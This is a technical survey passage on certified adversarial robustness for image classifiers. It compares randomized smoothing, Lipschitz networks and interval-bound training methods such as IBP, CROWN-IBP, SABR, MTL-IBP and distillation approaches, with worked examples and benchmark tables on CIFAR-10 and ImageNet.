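In 2019, smoothing reached 81% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. That result also holds at the smaller radius of 36/255, but the 36/255 leaderboard leaves out such implied results. Its only smoothing entry is 65.6%, also from 2019. LiResNet passed that in 2023, and Lipschitz networks have led the leaderboard since then. Even Cohen and colleagues' basic smoothing, with 61% at 0.25, was ahead of the 58.4% and 59.16% that Lipschitz networks reached at 36/255 two years later. LipNeXt was the first Lipschitz network to match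 smoothing's 81% from 2019, but only at 36/255, a little more than half the radius.

Smoothing probably still leads LipNeXt by two or three points at 36/255, although nobody seems to have published the measurement. The 81% figure is only a lower limit for smoothing. One-step denoising has a clean accuracy of 91.2% and certifies 79.3% at 0.25, and a straight line between these two points gives about 84.5% at 36/255. This kind of estimate works well for LiResNet++, where a line between the published values at 36/255 and 72/255 gives 69.2% at 0.25, close to the reported 69.5%.

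### The gap at larger radii

As the radius grows, LipNeXt loses certified accuracy about 1.7 times as fast as one-step denoising, which is why it is competitive at 36/255 but not at 0.25. LipNeXt starts at 92.7% clean accuracy and loses 37 points by 108/255 (0.424), while one-step denoising starts at 91.2% and loses only 26 points by 0.5. LipNeXt's published CIFAR-10 results are for multiples of 36/255, so they don't include 0.25, but interpolating linearly between the neighbouring results gives about 72%. That would beat the 69.5% in the table but still be nine points behind smoothing.

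At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the two families were close for a while. Hu and colleagues compared LiResNet++ with nine smoothing results at four radii from 0.25 to 1.0. It beat Cohen and colleagues' original method and the first version of denoised smoothing at all four. At 1.0 it certified 35.1%, which was 0.4 points less than one-step denoising and 4.9 less than the smoothing record at the time, 40%. Hedayatnia and colleagues have since reached 46.6%, widening the gap to 11.5 points. LipNeXt has no published result at this radius. It leads LiResNet++ by 3.6 points at 36/255 and 2.3 at 108/255, so it would probably close only a small part of the gap.

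No Lipschitz results exist for radius 2.0, but a model can't certify more inputs at 2.0 than at 1.0. The LiResNet++ model with 35.1% at 1.0 can therefore reach at most 35.1% at 2.0. On ImageNet, the best LipNeXt model is likewise limited to 22.4%, about half of smoothing's 42.2%.

On ImageNet, smoothing's certified accuracy is 45 points higher than LipNeXt's at radius 1.0 and at least 36 points higher at 36/255. Loose bounds can't be the main reason. The LipNeXt model for radius 1.0 classifies 41.0% of clean images correctly, so even a perfect verifier could not certify more than that. DensePure's certified accuracy is 26 points higher. At 36/255, LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 57.0% is also far below smoothing's certified accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of one-step denoising.

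### How the noise level shapes the smoothing curve

A smoothed classifier's curve depends mainly on its noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reran one-step denoising on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels, using the same denoiser and classifier without finetuning.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
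| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

With little noise, certified accuracy starts high, falls steeply and drops to zero at the sampling cap. With the 10,000 votes per image that Sun and colleagues used, the cap is a radius of about 0.8 at noise level 0.25 and 1.6 at noise level 0.5. With more noise, the classifier gets fewer images right at radius 0 but still certifies some at large radii. Noise level 0.25 leads at small radii, 0.5 takes the lead somewhere between radius 0.5 and 0.75, and 1.0 takes it just above radius 1.5.

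### How the loss shapes the Lipschitz curve

Lipschitz networks have no cap on the certified radius and no noise level. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, certified accuracy at 36/255 is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a margin above 0.2. At 108/255, the margin must be above 0.6. Changing the curve of certified accuracy against radius requires changing the distribution of margins, which depends heavily on the loss.

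Training can divide the scores by a number τ, called the temperature, before computing the loss. With two classes and a margin m, the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m/\tau}\right)$$

and the training signal that widens the margin is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(m/τ)). Suppose the frog image already has a margin of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, its training signal is still 90% as strong as that of an image exactly on the boundary between two classes. At a temperature of 0.05, it is only 3.6% as strong. A low temperature thus concentrates training on images that the network gets wrong or barely right, which favours clean accuracy. A high temperature keeps widening margins that are already adequate. Because the scores can change only so fast, wide margins around some images leave less room to separate the difficult ones. The curve then starts lower and falls more slowly.

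Prach and Lampert's AOL network (2022) has a curve of the second kind. AOL stands for "almost orthogonal layer", a layer that rescales the columns of its weight matrix just enough that it can't stretch any vector.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
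| LipNeXt, 512 million, generated data | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL's clean accuracy is three points lower than Cayley Large's, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 17 points higher. AOL also beats the smaller LipNeXt by almost six points at that radius, although its clean accuracy is 13 points lower. Hu and colleagues call this the only CIFAR-10 result without generated data where LipNeXt doesn't lead, but in their table SLL also beats LipNeXt at 108/255, with 47.1%. LipNeXt passes both AOL and SLL only with generated data.

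AOL's flat curve probably comes from its training rather than its layers. Hu and colleagues tried different constructions for the dense layers of LiResNet++ and trained them all the same way. AOL layers gave the lowest certified accuracy at every radius, including 50.0% at 108/255, compared with 53.5% for Hu and colleagues' own layers. This test changed only the dense layers, so it doesn't rule out some effect of AOL convolutions.

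LiResNet++ and LipNeXt control the margin mainly through the training radius. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Raising the test radius from 36/255 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

### One row, several models

Smoothing papers usually train or test at several noise levels and report the best one for each radius. Carlini and colleagues tested 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and they picked the best of the same three levels from every earlier paper in their comparison. They print the clean accuracy next to each result, which shows when the model changes. Their own ImageNet row has three different clean accuracies, so it covers three classifiers, one for each noise level.

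For a single board this is fair, because someone who needs radius 1.0 can choose the noise level that suits it. But no single model achieves all the figures in the row. In the CIFAR-10 rerun above, the best figures are 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 28.6% at radius 1.0. The classifier behind the first figure certifies nothing at 1.0, and the one behind the second gets only 49.5% at 0.5.

Lipschitz papers also report different models at different radii. The LiResNet++ figures of 69.5%, 52.2%, 41.7% and 35.1% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 come from four models, with clean accuracies of 87.0%, 74.3%, 70.0% and 68.1%. The first model has the same clean accuracy as the one that certifies 53.5% at 108/255. If that model's curve continued in a straight line, it would reach about 46% at radius 0.5. Training for the larger radius therefore seems to have added about 6 points there, and it lowered clean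 accuracy by almost 13 points. In contrast, each set of results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 comes from a single model.

### A noise level for each image

Dual Randomized Smoothing chooses a noise level for each image, with the aim of getting good results at both small and large radii from one system. Sun and colleagues found that the noise level that gives the largest certified radius varies widely between images. A clear picture of a frog may still be classified correctly under strong noise, which allows a large radius, while a difficult one may need weak noise to get the right label.

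The usual proof assumes one fixed noise level. If the level depends on the image, an attacker could change the image slightly so that the system switches to another level, where the vote may come out differently. Sun and colleagues proved that the level only has to stay constant within the certified region and can vary in any way outside it. Their proof builds on Salman and colleagues' Lipschitz argument. An earlier attempt based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma allowed the level to vary only very slightly.

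To guarantee a constant level, they smooth the choice itself:

1. A small network, the estimator, looks at noisy copies of the frog and votes for one of the levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. These copies always have noise of level 1.0. The usual formula gives a radius within which the vote can't change.
2. The classifier votes on fresh copies with the chosen noise level, which gives a label and a second radius.
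3. The certified radius is the smaller of the two.

Suppose the estimator chooses noise level 0.5 with a radius of 0.9, and the classifier answers "frog" with a radius of 0.64. The image gets the smaller radius, 0.64. If the estimator's radius were 0.4, the image would get 0.4, however clear the vote for "frog". Either vote can produce a false certificate, so each gets half of the allowed 0.1% error. With 100,000 votes at noise level 1.0, this split reduces a typical radius only from 2.290 to 2.288.

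To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues compute each training image's radius at each noise level, using just 100 noisy copies. They turn these radii into target probabilities proportional to e raised to the radius. Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give targets of about 14%, 71% and 14%, so the estimator is penalized heavily for choosing the wrong level. When the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the targets are almost equal, since the choice makes little difference to the radius. Another loss term makes the estimator's vote more consistent under noise. Afterwards, they finetune the classifier on the noise levels that the estimator picks.

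The next table compares CIFAR-10 results with fixed noise and with Multiscale, the method from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. Multiscale always uses the strongest noise that still yields a certificate.

| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at L2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise 0.5, no finetuning | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
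| Fixed noise 1.0, no finetuning | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Dual, no finetuning | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Multiscale, finetuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual, finetuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

With finetuning, the dual system beats Multiscale at every radius in the table except zero. At 0.5 its lead is about 6 points, which Sun and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.6%. But up to radius 1.25, a plain classifier with noise fixed at 0.5 and no finetuning does better than the finetuned dual system. The dual system is ahead only at radii where noise of 0.5 can't certify anything. It covers the whole range with one system, but scores several points lower than the plain classifier at the radii most papers report.

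The ImageNet results have the same pattern. The finetuned dual system certifies 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, while a classifier with fixed noise of 0.5 and without finetuning certifies 64.4% and 52.4%. At radius 2.0, that classifier certifies nothing and the dual system certifies 17.0%, but fixed noise of 1.0 certifies 24.0% and Multiscale 25.2%.

Certification takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Training takes more processing time than certification on ImageNet, where computing the radii for the estimator's training set took 42 hours on 128 of these cards.

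The choice of candidate noise levels involves the same trade-off between small and large radii. Without finetuning, a system that can choose only between 0.25 and 0.5 certifies 48.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 25.9% at 1.0, but none at 1.75. Adding a third noise level of 1.0 lets it certify some images at 1.75 but lowers the other two figures to 41.3% and 19.9%. The two-level system comes within three points of fixed noise 0.5 at radii 0.5 and 1.0 and is five points more accurate at radius zero. This is the strongest evidence in these tests for choosing the noise separately for each image.

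## Interval and relaxation training under L-infinity

Under L-infinity, a certificate must cover a box, with a separate range for each pixel value. Interval bounds start from these ranges, and research on certified training now concentrates on this norm. The best certified accuracy from such training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen only from 32% to 36% since 2018. At 2/255, methods that combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks have reached 65%.

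### Intervals through two units

Consider a picture with only two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.3, and a radius of 0.1. The value x₁ then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. A hidden layer computes

$$a=x_1-x_2,\qquad b=x_1+x_2-0.7$$

and the margin of "frog" over "cat" is ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) + 0.2.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) describes each range by its midpoint μ and half-width r. An affine layer with weights W and bias c turns them into

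$$\mu'=W\mu+c,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a, the midpoint is 0.2 and the half-width 0.2, so a lies between 0 and 0.4. For b, the midpoint is 0.1 and the half-width 0.2, so b lies between −0.1 and 0.3. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so one only has to apply it to both ends. This leaves the first range unchanged and cuts the second to 0 to 0.3. The lower bound on the margin is 0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, which proves nothing.

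The prediction is in fact safe, since the smallest margin anywhere in the box is 0.1. The interval calculation combines the lowest value of a, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest value of b, which requires x₁ = 0.6. Intervals record how far each unit can move but not which units move together. For example, x − x is always zero, but if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic subtracts one range from the other and gives −1 to 1. In a deep network, these errors compound across layers and grow exponentially with depth.

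### Training on interval bounds

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that a network can learn to keep these errors small. They take the worst score the intervals allow for the right class and the best score they allow for every other class. The training loss combines these worst-case scores with the ordinary ones:

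$$L=\kappa\,\ell(\text{ordinary scores})+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\text{worst-case scores})$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. Training starts with κ at 1 and the radius at 0, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and raises the radius to its target. The method did not work well without the gradual increase in the radius. Gowal and colleagues also bound the difference between two scores directly, instead of bounding each score and then subtracting. This avoids one case of the x − x problem, because the scores for "frog" and "cat" depend on the same hidden units.

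Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one epoch of interval training took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for Wong and colleagues' convex-relaxation method. This speed allowed Gowal and colleagues to train a network with 230,000 hidden units, about twice as many as Wong and colleagues' largest.

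At 8/255, IBP raised certified accuracy from 21.78% to 32.04%. At 2/255, it reached 50.02%, compared with 53.89% for Wong and colleagues. This was the only combination of dataset and radius in the comparison where IBP did worse.

### What complete verification adds

Interval bounds alone certify only 44.12% of images for the IBP network at 2/255. Gowal and colleagues added six points by running complete verification after training. They ran a commercial optimization program for up to ten minutes per image, tried a convex relaxation if it timed out, and counted the image as not certified if neither produced a proof. At 8/255 the same procedure raised the certified share only from 31.56% to 32.04%.

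Most later papers use branch and bound, which splits the problem at units whose range includes zero. In the example, b is such a unit:

1. If b is at least zero, ReLU(b) equals b and the margin simplifies to 0.9 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
2. If b is negative, ReLU(b) is zero and the margin is x₁ − x₂ + 0.2, which is at least 0.2.

The smaller of the two, 0.1, is the exact answer, which the interval calculation did not give. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the search is practical only if few units can switch between on and off within the box. Certified training reduces the number of these units. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many in an IBP network as in an adversarially trained one. They also ran complete verification on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and it certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

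### The linear relaxation in CROWN-IBP

A linear relaxation keeps track of how units depend on the input. It replaces each ReLU by a pair of straight lines, one above its curve and one below. For b between −0.1 and 0.3, the tightest upper line gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b)\le 0.75\,(b+0.1)$$

Since a is never negative, ReLU(a) equals a. Substituting both into the margin gives a lower bound in terms of the pixel values:

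$$\text{margin}\ge 0.25\,x_1-1.75\,x_2+0.65$$

Its minimum over the box is 0.05, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4. This is positive, so the image is certified. The relaxation succeeds because the contributions of x₁ through a and through b partly cancel before it takes the worst case.

Computing such bounds for every hidden unit takes a lot of time and memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, therefore used intervals for the hidden units and a linear relaxation called CROWN only for the final margins, as in the example. Their method, CROWN-IBP, keeps the loss of Gowal and colleagues but replaces the worst-case margin by a weighted average:

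$$(1-\beta)\,m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

Both terms are valid lower bounds, so their average is also a valid lower bound. The tighter term helps most at the start of training, when interval bounds are so loose that pure IBP often diverges.

CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 53.97% at 2/255 and 33.06% at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues compare the first figure with the IBP network's 44.12%, which was certified using interval bounds alone. Complete verification had already raised the IBP network's result to 50.02%, the leaderboard figure, so CROWN-IBP's gain over it is about four points rather than ten. A 2020 version of CROWN-IBP bounds the final loss directly instead of bounding one margin per class, which saves computation when there are many classes. This version reached 33.38% at 8/255.

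### Why looser bounds train better networks

Intervals are the loosest bounds, yet training with them has mostly produced higher certified accuracy than training with tighter ones. Wong and colleagues' relaxation is far more precise than intervals on ordinary networks, but at 8/255 the network trained with it had certified accuracy ten points lower than IBP's. When Mao and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP and plain IBP carefully, CROWN-IBP also trailed at 8/255, with 32.59% compared with 35.28%. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP is about a point ahead.

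Zhang and colleagues suspected that linear relaxations constrain the weights too much. They trained a small MNIST network while raising the radius from 0 to 0.3. With Wong and colleagues' method, the norm of the second layer's weights did not grow, and at a radius of about 0.2 it began to shrink and the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing and the error stayed low. This fits Wong and colleagues' observation that their training drives many filters to zero, but it does not explain why a tighter bound should have that effect.

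Lee and colleagues argued in 2021 that tight relaxations give a less smooth loss, which gradient descent has more trouble minimizing. In 2022, Jovanović and colleagues found that tight relaxations can also make the loss overly sensitive to the weights and cause it to jump. A relaxation also needs a line below the ReLU, and CROWN gives this line slope 1 if the positive part of the range is longer and slope 0 if the negative part is longer. The range of b is −0.19 to 0.2, so the slope is 1. If a weight update changed the range to −0.21 to 0.2, the slope would switch to 0 and the final bound could jump. The ends of an interval, in contrast, change gradually as the weights change.

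If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should make tight relaxations more useful for training. Balauca and colleagues have tried this with Gaussian smoothing, but Mao and colleagues still describe intervals as the most effective bound for training.

A network can also adapt to the bounds used in training, so their looseness on ordinary networks matters less. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 8/255. Intervals certified 26.66% of images, CROWN 17.32%, and Wong and colleagues' relaxation 8.56%. The usually tighter methods can do worse because a lower bounding line with slope 1 allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces, while the interval's lower bound is zero.

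### COLT and short-warmup IBP

COLT, by Balunović and Vechev (2020), combines a relaxation with adversarial training by attacking the network's hidden activations instead of the image. It computes a convex region that contains every activation the permitted images can produce at one layer, searches that region for the point with the highest loss, and trains the later layers on that point. It then moves to the next layer. The region can also include activations that no permitted image produces, and the search covers those too.

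*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, which introduced COLT, reports 60.5% certified accuracy at 2/255, 6.5 points more than CROWN-IBP. IBP-R (2022) matched COLT at small radii with a simpler loss, certifying about 62% at 2/255. It trains on adversarial examples and penalizes the size of the relaxation at ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive. At 8/255, it certified only 27.55%, less than the original IBP.

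Short-warmup IBP (2021), by Shi and colleagues, fixed the unstable start of interval training. With ordinary initial weights, the intervals widen rapidly from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues rescaled the initial weights to keep this growth constant, added a regularization term to stop too many units from being permanently on or off, and placed batch normalization before every ReLU. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over the current batch of images.

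These changes raised certified accuracy at 8/255 to 34.97%, almost three points above the original IBP. Certified accuracy at 2/255 was 52.85%, well below COLT's. Later interval methods adopted all three changes.

### SABR and smaller boxes

SABR (2023), by Müller and colleagues, propagates intervals from only a small part of the permitted region. For the frog picture, it works as follows:

1. Attack the network to find a permitted picture with a high loss.
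2. Draw a small box around that picture, moving it inwards if it would stick out of the permitted region.
3. Propagate the small box with IBP and train on the resulting worst-case scores.

The radius of the small box is a fixed fraction of the full radius. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reran SABR with a fraction of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. The box therefore allows each value to change by 0.02 brightness steps at the smaller radius and 5.6 at the larger. At 2/255, SABR also shrinks the range after every ReLU towards zero.

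The training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because an image with a higher loss may lie outside the small box. The certificates are still valid because the verifier checks the full region after training. But the network no longer has tight interval bounds over that region, so more of its certificates depend on complete verification.

SABR reached 62.84% certified accuracy at 2/255 with 79.24% clean accuracy, the latter 12 points higher than short-warmup IBP's. At 8/255, it improved on short-warmup IBP by less than 0.2 points in certified accuracy but by 3.4 points in clean accuracy.

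TAPS, also from 2023, propagates intervals through the network's early layers and runs an attack on the later ones. Intervals overestimate the worst case and attacks underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS, which combines TAPS with SABR's small box, reached 62.98% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### CC-IBP and MTL-IBP

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024) showed that much simpler mixtures work at least as well. It defines a loss as expressive if raising a single parameter α from 0 to 1 moves the loss continuously from the adversarial loss to the interval loss without ever decreasing it. SABR's loss has this property, but CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are simpler to compute because they only average the results of one attack and one set of interval bounds.

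CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes the loss:

$$L_{\text{CC}}=\ell\big((1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,m_{\text{IBP}}\big)$$

MTL-IBP computes the two losses and then averages them:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,\ell(m_{\text{adv}})+\alpha\,\ell(m_{\text{IBP}})$$

Suppose "frog" leads "cat" by 2 on the attacked picture (m_adv = 2), but the interval lower bound on that margin is −8 (m_IBP = −8). With only these two classes and α = 0.01, CC-IBP takes the weighted average of the margins, 1.9, and computes a loss of 0.14. MTL-IBP takes the weighted average of the two losses, 0.13 and 8.0, and gets 0.21. A very loose interval bound therefore has more influence on MTL-IBP at the same α, and because cross-entropy is convex, MTL-IBP's loss can never be lower than CC-IBP's. This may be why the best α at 2/255 is smaller for MTL-IBP (0.004) than for CC-IBP (0.01). At 8/255 both use 0.5.

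At 2/255, both methods also run the attack over a region with 2.1 times the target radius. CC-IBP set the published record at 2/255, with 63.78% certified and 80.09% clean accuracy. MTL-IBP had the best result at 8/255, with 35.44% certified and 53.35% clean accuracy.

### Retuning the older methods

The published gains partly reflect better tuning and verification. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in a common library, CTBench, with the same seven-layer network and complete verifier. They corrected batch normalization, which earlier code had computed inconsistently, and tuned the strength of the weight penalty so that training and validation accuracy roughly matched.

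At 2/255, these changes raised certified accuracy from 52.85% to 55.99% for IBP, from 53.97% to 57.11% for CROWN-IBP, and from 63.24% to 64.41% for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4. At 8/255, its lead in certified accuracy fell from 0.47 points to 0.13, or 13 test images, but it still led by almost six points in clean accuracy, 54.28% to 48.51%.

Mao and colleagues also measured how close each network's interval bounds are to the tightest possible ones. At 2/255, networks with looser intervals had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had intervals far wider than necessary. At 8/255, all the networks had much tighter intervals, and tightness had no clear relation to certified accuracy. It seems best to constrain the network only lightly at 2/255 and rely on complete verification to prove robustness, but at 8/255 a lightly constrained network is too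 hard to verify.

Further progress has to come mainly from training, because better verifiers could add little. Attacks on the retuned MTL-IBP network leave 67.69% of images correctly classified at 2/255 and 36.02% at 8/255, so even a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points at the smaller radius and 0.6 at the larger one.

### Learning from networks that cannot be certified

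Adversarially trained networks have much higher clean accuracy and withstand attacks better than networks trained for certification, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Two 2026 papers use distillation, in which an adversarially trained network serves as the teacher for a network trained for certification.

De Palma built CC-Dist on CC-IBP, which he had co-developed. CC-Dist adds a loss term that pulls the student's features, the activations just before its last layer, towards the teacher's features on the clean image. The target stays the same when the student sees an attacked version of that image.

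The new term uses the same mixture of attacks and intervals as CC-IBP. Suppose a feature is 1.0 in the teacher and 0.8 in the student on the attacked frog, and the student's interval for it runs from 0 to 3. With α = 0.5, each end of the interval moves halfway towards 0.8, giving 0.4 to 1.9. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end, here 0.9² = 0.81. With α = 0.01, the interval shrinks to 0.792 to 0.822, so the penalty depends almost entirely on the attacked picture.

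Over six training runs at 2/255, CC-Dist averaged 64.43% certified and 81.59% clean accuracy, compared with 63.51% and 79.83% for CC-IBP under the same conditions. Both gains are larger than the variation between runs. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by a percentage point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs. The 2/255 teacher had 88.23% clean accuracy, but the verifier certified its predictions on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, compared with 64.4% for the student. Students performed worse when their teachers had ordinary training.

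CC-Dist adds little training time on CIFAR-10, where a run takes about four and a half hours. Verifying a CC-Dist network on the test set at 2/255 takes an estimated 30 hours, compared with 20 for CC-IBP.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Their AD-CERT loss is

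$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked picture are from the teacher's on the clean one. It replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP and leaves the interval term unchanged. If the teacher gives "frog" a probability of 80% and "cat" 10%, the student's ideal margin between the two is log 8, or about 2.1. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, so its loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds.

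AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, the highest reported for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is lower than CC-Dist's at both radii.

In a controlled comparison, Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 5.4 points at 2/255. But their rerun of CC-Dist certified only 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's result, and De Palma's six runs varied far too little for chance to explain the gap. Melis and colleagues used the same main settings as De Palma and name the teacher as the main remaining difference. AD-CERT leads De Palma's best reported figure by half a point, which is a more plausible estimate of its advantage.

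### The CIFAR-10 results

The table lists the published figures next to the retuned ones. Dashes in the clean columns mark leaderboard results listed without a clean accuracy. COLT has no leaderboard entry at 8/255.

| Method | 2/255, certified | 2/255, clean | 8/255, certified | 8/255, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | 50.02% | – | 32.04% | – |
| CROWN-IBP, 2019 | 53.97% | 71.52% | 33.06% | – |
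| COLT, 2020 | 60.5% | – | – | – |
| Short-warmup IBP, 2021 | 52.85% | 66.84% | 34.97% | 48.94% |
| SABR, 2023 | 62.84% | 79.24% | 35.13% | 52.38% |
| STAPS, 2023 | 62.98% | 79.76% | 34.65% | 52.82% |
| CC-IBP, 2024 | 63.78% | 80.09% | 35.27% | 53.71% |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 | 63.24% | 80.11% | 35.44% | 53.35% |
| IBP, retuned 2025 | 55.99% | 67.49% | 35.28% | 48.51% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned 2025 | 57.11% | 67.60% | 32.59% | 48.25% |
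| SABR, retuned 2025 | 63.61% | 77.86% | 35.34% | 52.71% |
| STAPS, retuned 2025 | 64.21% | 77.05% | 35.11% | 51.49% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned 2025 | 64.41% | 78.82% | 35.41% | 54.28% |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 64.60% | 81.55% | 35.52% | 55.13% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 65.08% | 79.21% | 35.84% | 53.69% |

At 2/255, most of the progress came from COLT and SABR, which added attacks to the training loss. Certified accuracy has risen by 2.2 points since SABR, and retuning SABR alone achieves 0.8 points of that gain. Smoothing has a higher converted figure at 2/255, and SortNet, a Lipschitz network, is ahead at 8/255, so interval and relaxation training leads at neither radius.

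At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by less than a point since 2021. The standard error of each result is about half a point, so the ranking of recent methods is uncertain. AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist is 0.32 points, and another AD-CERT run with the same settings scored 0.24 points lower. De Palma acknowledges that his paper and its predecessors tuned their settings on the evaluation images, which tends to inflate such small gains. He suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius. Mao and colleagues found that every certified training method they used left fewer units active on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, so the networks use less of their capacity.

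### Smaller versions of ImageNet

Certified training has no leaderboard result on full-size ImageNet. Papers on it instead use two reduced versions with images of 64 by 64 pixels, about a twelfth as many values as full-size images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training images. Downscaled ImageNet, or ImageNet64, keeps all 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. The radius on both is 1/255.

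Gowal and colleagues trained the first network with useful certificates on ImageNet64 in 2018. It certified 6.13% of images, compared with 0.1% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Its clean accuracy was 15.96%, while the same kind of network reached 51.16% with ordinary training.

The next table shows the strongest results that De Palma and Melis and colleagues list for each method, including later reruns. Exp-IBP is a third expressive loss from the paper that introduced CC-IBP and MTL-IBP.

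| Method | TinyImageNet, certified | TinyImageNet, clean | ImageNet64, certified | ImageNet64, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 19.82% | 26.77% | 6.13% | 15.96% |
| CROWN-IBP | 22.14% | 28.44% | 8.73% | 16.23% |
| SABR | 25.85% | 38.68% | 12.39% | 20.33% |
| Exp-IBP | 26.18% | 38.71% | 13.30% | 22.73% |
| MTL-IBP | 27.73% | 35.97% | – | – |
| CC-IBP, rerun by De Palma | 26.53% | 41.28% | 13.69% | 25.94% |
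| CC-Dist | 27.88% | 43.78% | 13.96% | 28.17% |
| AD-CERT | 28.19% | 40.06% | – | – |

On ImageNet64, certified accuracy has more than doubled since 2018, although CC-Dist still certifies only about one image in seven. Some of the recent gain came from giving the interval term less weight. When De Palma lowered CC-IBP's α from 0.05 to 0.005, certified accuracy was 0.4 points higher than the best result in the original paper, and clean accuracy was 3.2 points higher. Distillation then added 0.6 points of certified accuracy and 2.2 points of clean accuracy, averaged over six runs. Verifying the 50,000 validation images took roughly 12 days, three times as long as training.

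## How the L-infinity leader changes with the radius

On CIFAR-10, randomized smoothing has the highest certified accuracy at L-infinity radius 2/255, and Lipschitz networks have the highest at 8/255. Smoothing certifies an L2 ball, which must be converted into an L-infinity radius, and the conversion reduces certified accuracy more as the radius or the image grows. The Lipschitz networks that lead at 8/255 use units that measure L-infinity distances directly, and they are different from the Lipschitz networks that hold the L2 records.

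### Fitting a box into a ball

Suppose an attacker may change each of the d values in an image by at most ε. The squared length of the perturbation δ is a sum of d terms, none of them larger than ε², so

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}\le\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

An L2 certificate of radius ε√d therefore covers the whole L-infinity box. A smaller radius would miss the box's corners, which are exactly ε√d from the image and which an attacker can reach by changing every value by ε.

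The table's last column gives the lowest noise level at which smoothing can reach the required radius with 100,000 unanimous votes.

| Dataset and L-infinity radius | L2 radius needed | Minimum noise level |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.435 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.91 |
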